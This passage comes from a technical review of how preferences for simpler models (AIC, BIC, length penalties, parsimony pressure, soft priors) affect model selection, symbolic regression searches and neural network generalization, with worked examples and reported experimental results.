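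| Rule | Misses the real component | Admits at least one of 100 useless terms | Data points needed to cut misses to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 21% | Almost 100% | 1,450 |
| BIC | 65% | 58% | 3,400 |
| BIC plus log 100 nats | 96% | 0.6% | 6,100 |

The strictest rule still predicts best of the three here. Missing the component adds 5 to the expected χ² on new readings at the same positions. If the terms are independent and the search adds every one that passes, about 16 useless terms pass AIC and together add about 57. The two kinds of mistake together raise the expected χ² by about 59 under AIC, 11 under BIC and 5 under the strictest rule.

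The ranking changes if more of the candidates are real. With more than about six real components of this strength, BIC predicts better than the strictest rule, and with more than about 23, AIC predicts better than BIC. A designer choosing a rule therefore needs some idea of how many real components to expect. Prediction may also be the wrong test, because a chemist may care more about a missing process than about a small loss of fit, as with the AutoREC circuit that was too simple for the carbon dioxide device.

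*Personalizable Models of Cardiac Elasticity with Physics-informed Symbolic Regression* (2025) measured how much fit a search loses when it penalizes length. Its program, CHESRA, evolves formulas for the energy that heart muscle stores when it deforms. CHESRA minimizes the error plus α times the formula's length, and the researchers tried 2,048 combinations of α and other settings. Without a penalty, the median length was 35. With α at 0.005 or more, the formulas had a length of at most 10, but their errors were 0.01 or higher. At α = 0.005, a length of 10 adds a penalty of 0.05, five times an error of 0.01, so a longer formula can rarely reduce the error enough to offset its larger penalty. But a closer fit can come from real structure or from noise, so these results don't show how much real structure the short formulas missed.

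### Routes that pass through larger programs

A preference for smaller models can also keep a search from reaching the model with the highest reward. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* proves this for the simple one-program search described earlier, when that search breaks ties in favor of smaller trees.

The proof uses a variant of the MAJORITY problem called +c-MAJORITY, in which a variable adds a point to the score only if it appears at least c more times than its opposite. If c = 2, a variable that is missing from the tree needs two copies to add a point. But the search changes one leaf at a time, and it rejects the first copy because the tree gets larger without scoring more. Without the size preference, the search accepts that copy as a neutral change, and the number of copies then drifts up and down at random until there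 are enough to add the point.

The search with the size preference has one way around this. It can replace a useless leaf with the missing variable, which keeps the size the same. But a short counting argument shows that this isn't enough if the starting tree has fewer leaves than there are variables. Call the number of variables n, and consider the number of leaves minus the score:

- An insertion adds one leaf and has to add a point, so the difference stays the same.
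- A replacement keeps the number of leaves and can't lower the score, so the difference can't rise.
- A deletion removes a leaf and can't lower the score, so the difference falls.

The number of leaves minus the score starts below n and never rises. A complete solution has at least 2n leaves and a score of n, so its difference is at least n and the search can never reach it.

In experiments with c = 2, the search with the size preference also failed when it started with ten leaves per variable. Without the preference, it solved the problem in roughly 28 n log n evaluations.

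The researchers fixed the search while keeping the size preference. They start with several random trees and prune each one. Then they repeatedly join two trees under a new node, prune the result, and keep it if it scores at least as well as the original. Because the pruned trees contain no useless leaves, every variable that scores in either tree also scores in the joined one. In a random tree with ten leaves per variable, about 31% of the variables score when c = 2. The chance that a given variable scores in none of twenty such trees is therefore only about 0.05%, so nearly every variable would score once the trees are joined.

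Dropping the size preference doesn't solve the problem in every variant. In 2/3-SUPERMAJORITY, a variable scores if at least two thirds of its appearances are positive, and each further copy earns a smaller bonus (one copy is worth 1.5 points, two are worth 1.75 and three are worth 1.875). Without a size preference, the tree fills up with leaves, and some variables almost certainly never score.

| Problem | Smaller tree wins ties | No size preference | Smaller tree wins ties, with joining |
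|---|---|---|---|
| +c-MAJORITY | Fails from a small starting tree | Succeeds in experiments | Succeeds |
| 2/3-MAJORITY (no bonus for extra copies) | Succeeds | Succeeds in experiments, but more slowly | Succeeds |
| 2/3-SUPERMAJORITY | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

These are artificial problems in which the shape of the tree doesn't matter, and practical systems don't use this form of crossover. But formula searches may also lose routes to good formulas. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* reports that AIC and BIC have guided evolutionary searches successfully, while stronger description-length penalties can make a search settle too early or return formulas that are too simple. Soltani and colleagues got good results when they used description length to choose among finished formulas, so a rule that works well for the final choice may still work poorly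 for guiding the search.

### Stopping at the first simple rule

Some searches try every simple candidate before any complex one. In *REACOMP*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs, called solvers, that search for rules this way without using a language model. In one test, SLR-Bench, each of 1,000 puzzles describes the cars of several trains, and the solver has to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. It tries rules with one condition, then two, and so on, and stops at the first that classifies every train correctly.

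On the puzzles they solved, the two solvers gave rules with an average of 0.76 and 1.09 fewer conditions than the reference. Naik and colleagues attribute this to the many shorter rules that are equivalent to the reference. Language models searching directly also gave shorter rules, by 0.61 or 0.83 conditions, so trying simple rules first can't be the only cause. The averages aren't strictly comparable, because each covers only the puzzles that one system solved.

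A shorter rule could also fit every example in the puzzle and still be wrong. Suppose the true rule is that eastbound trains have a short red car, and every red car in the examples happens to be short. The rule "has a red car" fits all the examples, and the solver stops there. That rule would misclassify a westbound train with a long red car, but the error would go unnoticed because the benchmark doesn't test rules on new trains.

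Telling agents to prefer simple rules doesn't guarantee simple answers. A second test, on rewriting strings of letters, also gave this instruction, but on the harder tasks the agents' answers were about 5 and 8 points more complex than the reference answers on the benchmark's complexity measure.

Naik and colleagues then limited the number of rewriting rules on 3,077 tasks that used real data on how sounds changed between an ancestral language and its descendants. A task counts as solved if the rules reproduce every example.

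| Limit on rules | Tasks solved | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.9% | 26.4 |
| One per example | 43.8% | 10.5 |
| One per two examples | 31.9% | 6.5 |
| One per three examples | 30.5% | 4.8 |
| One per five examples | 29.6% | 3.6 |

The researchers conclude that about 30% of the tasks have compact solutions and that the solver otherwise patches individual words. The leveling off near 30% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every task was allowed at least two rules and half the tasks have four examples or fewer. For those tasks, limits of one rule per two, three or five examples all allow exactly two rules, so tightening the limit changed nothing.

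The 40-point drop is a loss of fit. Some of the remaining short rules match known sound changes, such as an initial *b* becoming *f* in Amis, a language of Taiwan. The researchers recommend testing on held-out words, which would show how much real structure the limit removed.

### When a complex model serves science better

Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), question whether scientists should prefer simple models at all. They distinguish two kinds of parsimony. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, and parsimonious by constraints if it can fit few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical parts but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex by components and parsimonious by constraints. The one-parameter formula that can store any data set is parsimonious by components but not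 by constraints.

They mainly argue that simple models mislead when they leave out something that matters. In one example, the relationship between a LEGO set's price and the minimum age on its box can come out positive, negative or zero, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. However, these models estimate different things. Sets for older children can cost more because they have more pieces, yet cost no more than other sets with the same number of pieces.

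A simple model can also misdirect later research. Dubova and colleagues describe a simulation in which scientists worked with flawed models of their world. Those who chose experiments at random ended up with models that predicted better than the models of those who used their current model to choose.

The philosopher Winsberg argues in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* that scientific progress no longer requires simple theories. Winsberg's main example is AlphaFold, a machine-learning system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

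### How a model with many parameters can be simple

Dubova and colleagues illustrate double descent with polynomials fitted to data from a cubic curve. The straight line and the degree-20 polynomial predict poorly, but the cubic and the degree-1,000 polynomial predict well.

Once a model has more parameters than data points, many parameter settings usually fit the data perfectly, so the fitting method determines which one the model uses. Suppose the model is y = ax + bx² and the only data point is y = 2 at x = 1. Any a and b that add up to 2 fit exactly, but the prediction at x = 2 is 6 when a = b = 1 and −1,996 when a = 1,002 and b = −1,000. A common fitting method chooses the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients, which here is a = b = 1.

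Wilson therefore looks at how many parameters the data determine. One measure of this is the effective dimensionality,

N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α),

where λᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves along one direction in parameter space and α is a reference level. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, λ is 100 in two directions and 0.001 in the other 998, and α is 1. Then N_eff is about 3. Trained networks with more parameters can have a lower effective dimensionality than smaller ones. Wilson suggests that settings with many flat directions, which tend to predict well, take up a growing share of the parameter space as networks get larger, but considers the full explanation an open question.

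A mathematical guarantee supports the same view. If a model compresses to C bits under a code chosen before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

√[(C log 2 + 2 log C + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

For a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, with a million training examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap between training error and true error is 5.9 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a huge network has a good guarantee if it compresses well.

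Wilson's practical advice is to use a flexible class of models with a soft preference for simplicity, which makes complex models costly without ruling them out. For a polynomial with coefficients wⱼ, one could minimize

−log p(y | f) + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

If γ is 2, a coefficient of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.02 on x and 10.24 on x¹⁰. The polynomial can still use x¹⁰ if the data strongly support it. Wilson compared a degree-15 polynomial with this kind of penalty to unpenalized polynomials of degrees 2 and 15. On three problems of differing complexity, the penalized polynomial predicted at least as well as the others for every amount of data. Wilson also describes work in which a soft preference for symmetry often did as well as building an exact symmetry into a network, and much better when the data were only roughly symmetric.

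The strength of the preference matters. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied that strength while keeping the network's structure fixed. Their networks learned functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no answer. Each network trained on the answers for 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and predicted the rest. About 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training answers, and one picked at random predicts the others no better than guessing. The researchers measured a function's complexity by how poorly its list of 128 answers compresses.

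Networks with a narrow spread of starting weights strongly favored simple functions. A wider spread weakened this preference and made predictions much worse for simple targets. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets. The spread matters because the number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. With the narrow spread, the probability of each function roughly halves per bit, so the two effects cancel and complex functions don't crowd out simple ones. With the wide spread, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but complex functions were so numerous that together they were more likely than the simple ones.

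Mingard and colleagues also tried a hard cap that discarded every function above a chosen complexity. When the cap was below the target's complexity, the networks usually couldn't fit the training data. Raising the cap above the target's complexity made little difference for the networks with the strong preference, because they rarely found functions more complex than the target. A designer who doesn't know the target's complexity therefore risks less with a strong soft preference than with a cap. However, in the cases the researchers examined closely, the function these networks found most often was typically simpler than the target.

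### Reasons to want a small model anyway

A model that behaves simply can still be hard to read if it has many coefficients. Dubova and colleagues accept that models with few parts are often easier to use, citing small decision trees that help doctors decide which accident victims to treat first. They argue that new methods for explaining large models weaken this advantage. But explaining what a network does is different from having a formula that a colleague can check by hand.

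Scientists also often want the parameters to mean something. In the single-reading example, a could be 1 or 1,002, so we can't learn anything about the world from its fitted value. A chemist who reads a resistance from a circuit needs data that determine its value.

A soft penalty on parts helps only partly. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) applies one to networks whose connections are adjustable one-variable functions. Each connection has several candidate terms, each with a gate p between 0 and 1. The penalty is the sum of w·p over all terms, where the weight w can be larger for more complex terms. Training can then close gates gradually instead of deleting terms outright. But according to the paper, the penalty approximates the number of parameters the network keeps, which can include some that the data can't determine.

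Scarce data are another reason to prefer small models. Dubova and colleagues note that each part of a model that is only loosely connected to the measurements makes the other parts harder to estimate. They also cite research on predicting reoffending and the futures of disadvantaged families, where there is little evidence that complex models predict better than models with a few important variables.

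However, they don't think small data sets require small models. Wilson points out that Gaussian processes, which are extremely flexible, often do best on small data sets. The disagreement is partly about where the missing information should come from. With ten readings, a very flexible model depends heavily on its built-in preference. If that preference suits the problem, the model can predict well, but Mingard and colleagues note that no preference helps on average across all possible targets. A small formula also has built-in assumptions, but a reader can see more of them.

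### Keeping complex models available during the search

Dubova and colleagues suggest learning a complex model and then compressing it. They cite studies in which simple models compressed from complex ones captured more of the data's structure than simple models trained directly. In one application, psychologists fitted a complex model to about 40 million moral judgments and used it to improve a simpler theory of how people make them.

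For formula searches, the evidence is less direct. In *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*, Fisher-geometric pruning made many evolved formulas more accurate, but Operon had already favored short formulas while producing them. The experiments therefore don't show whether searching without a preference for simplicity and then pruning would do better. Pruning also can't restore a component that the search never found, and without that preference, useless parts can keep a search from making progress, as they do on 2/3-SUPERMAJORITY.

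Another option is to start with a weak penalty and raise it gradually, so that neutral drift can produce larger models before the penalty removes their unnecessary parts. In SAAS, the nearest controlled comparison, delaying the penalty improved accuracy, but that penalty applied to searches for information rather than model size.

PySR's crowding penalty may also help, because a large formula can stay in the search long enough to be improved. *Generalized Parton Distributions from Symbolic Regression* (2025), which uses PySR to study the internal structure of particles such as protons, notes that a fixed penalty leaves few complex candidates, but it doesn't test whether the crowding penalty helps the search find more real components.

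A direct test could run one search program on formulas that contain a known weak component, giving equal computing time to each of four methods: a fixed penalty, a rising penalty, a crowding penalty, and no penalty followed by pruning. Counting both the real components missed and the useless ones kept would show whether a method reduces one kind of error without increasing the other.
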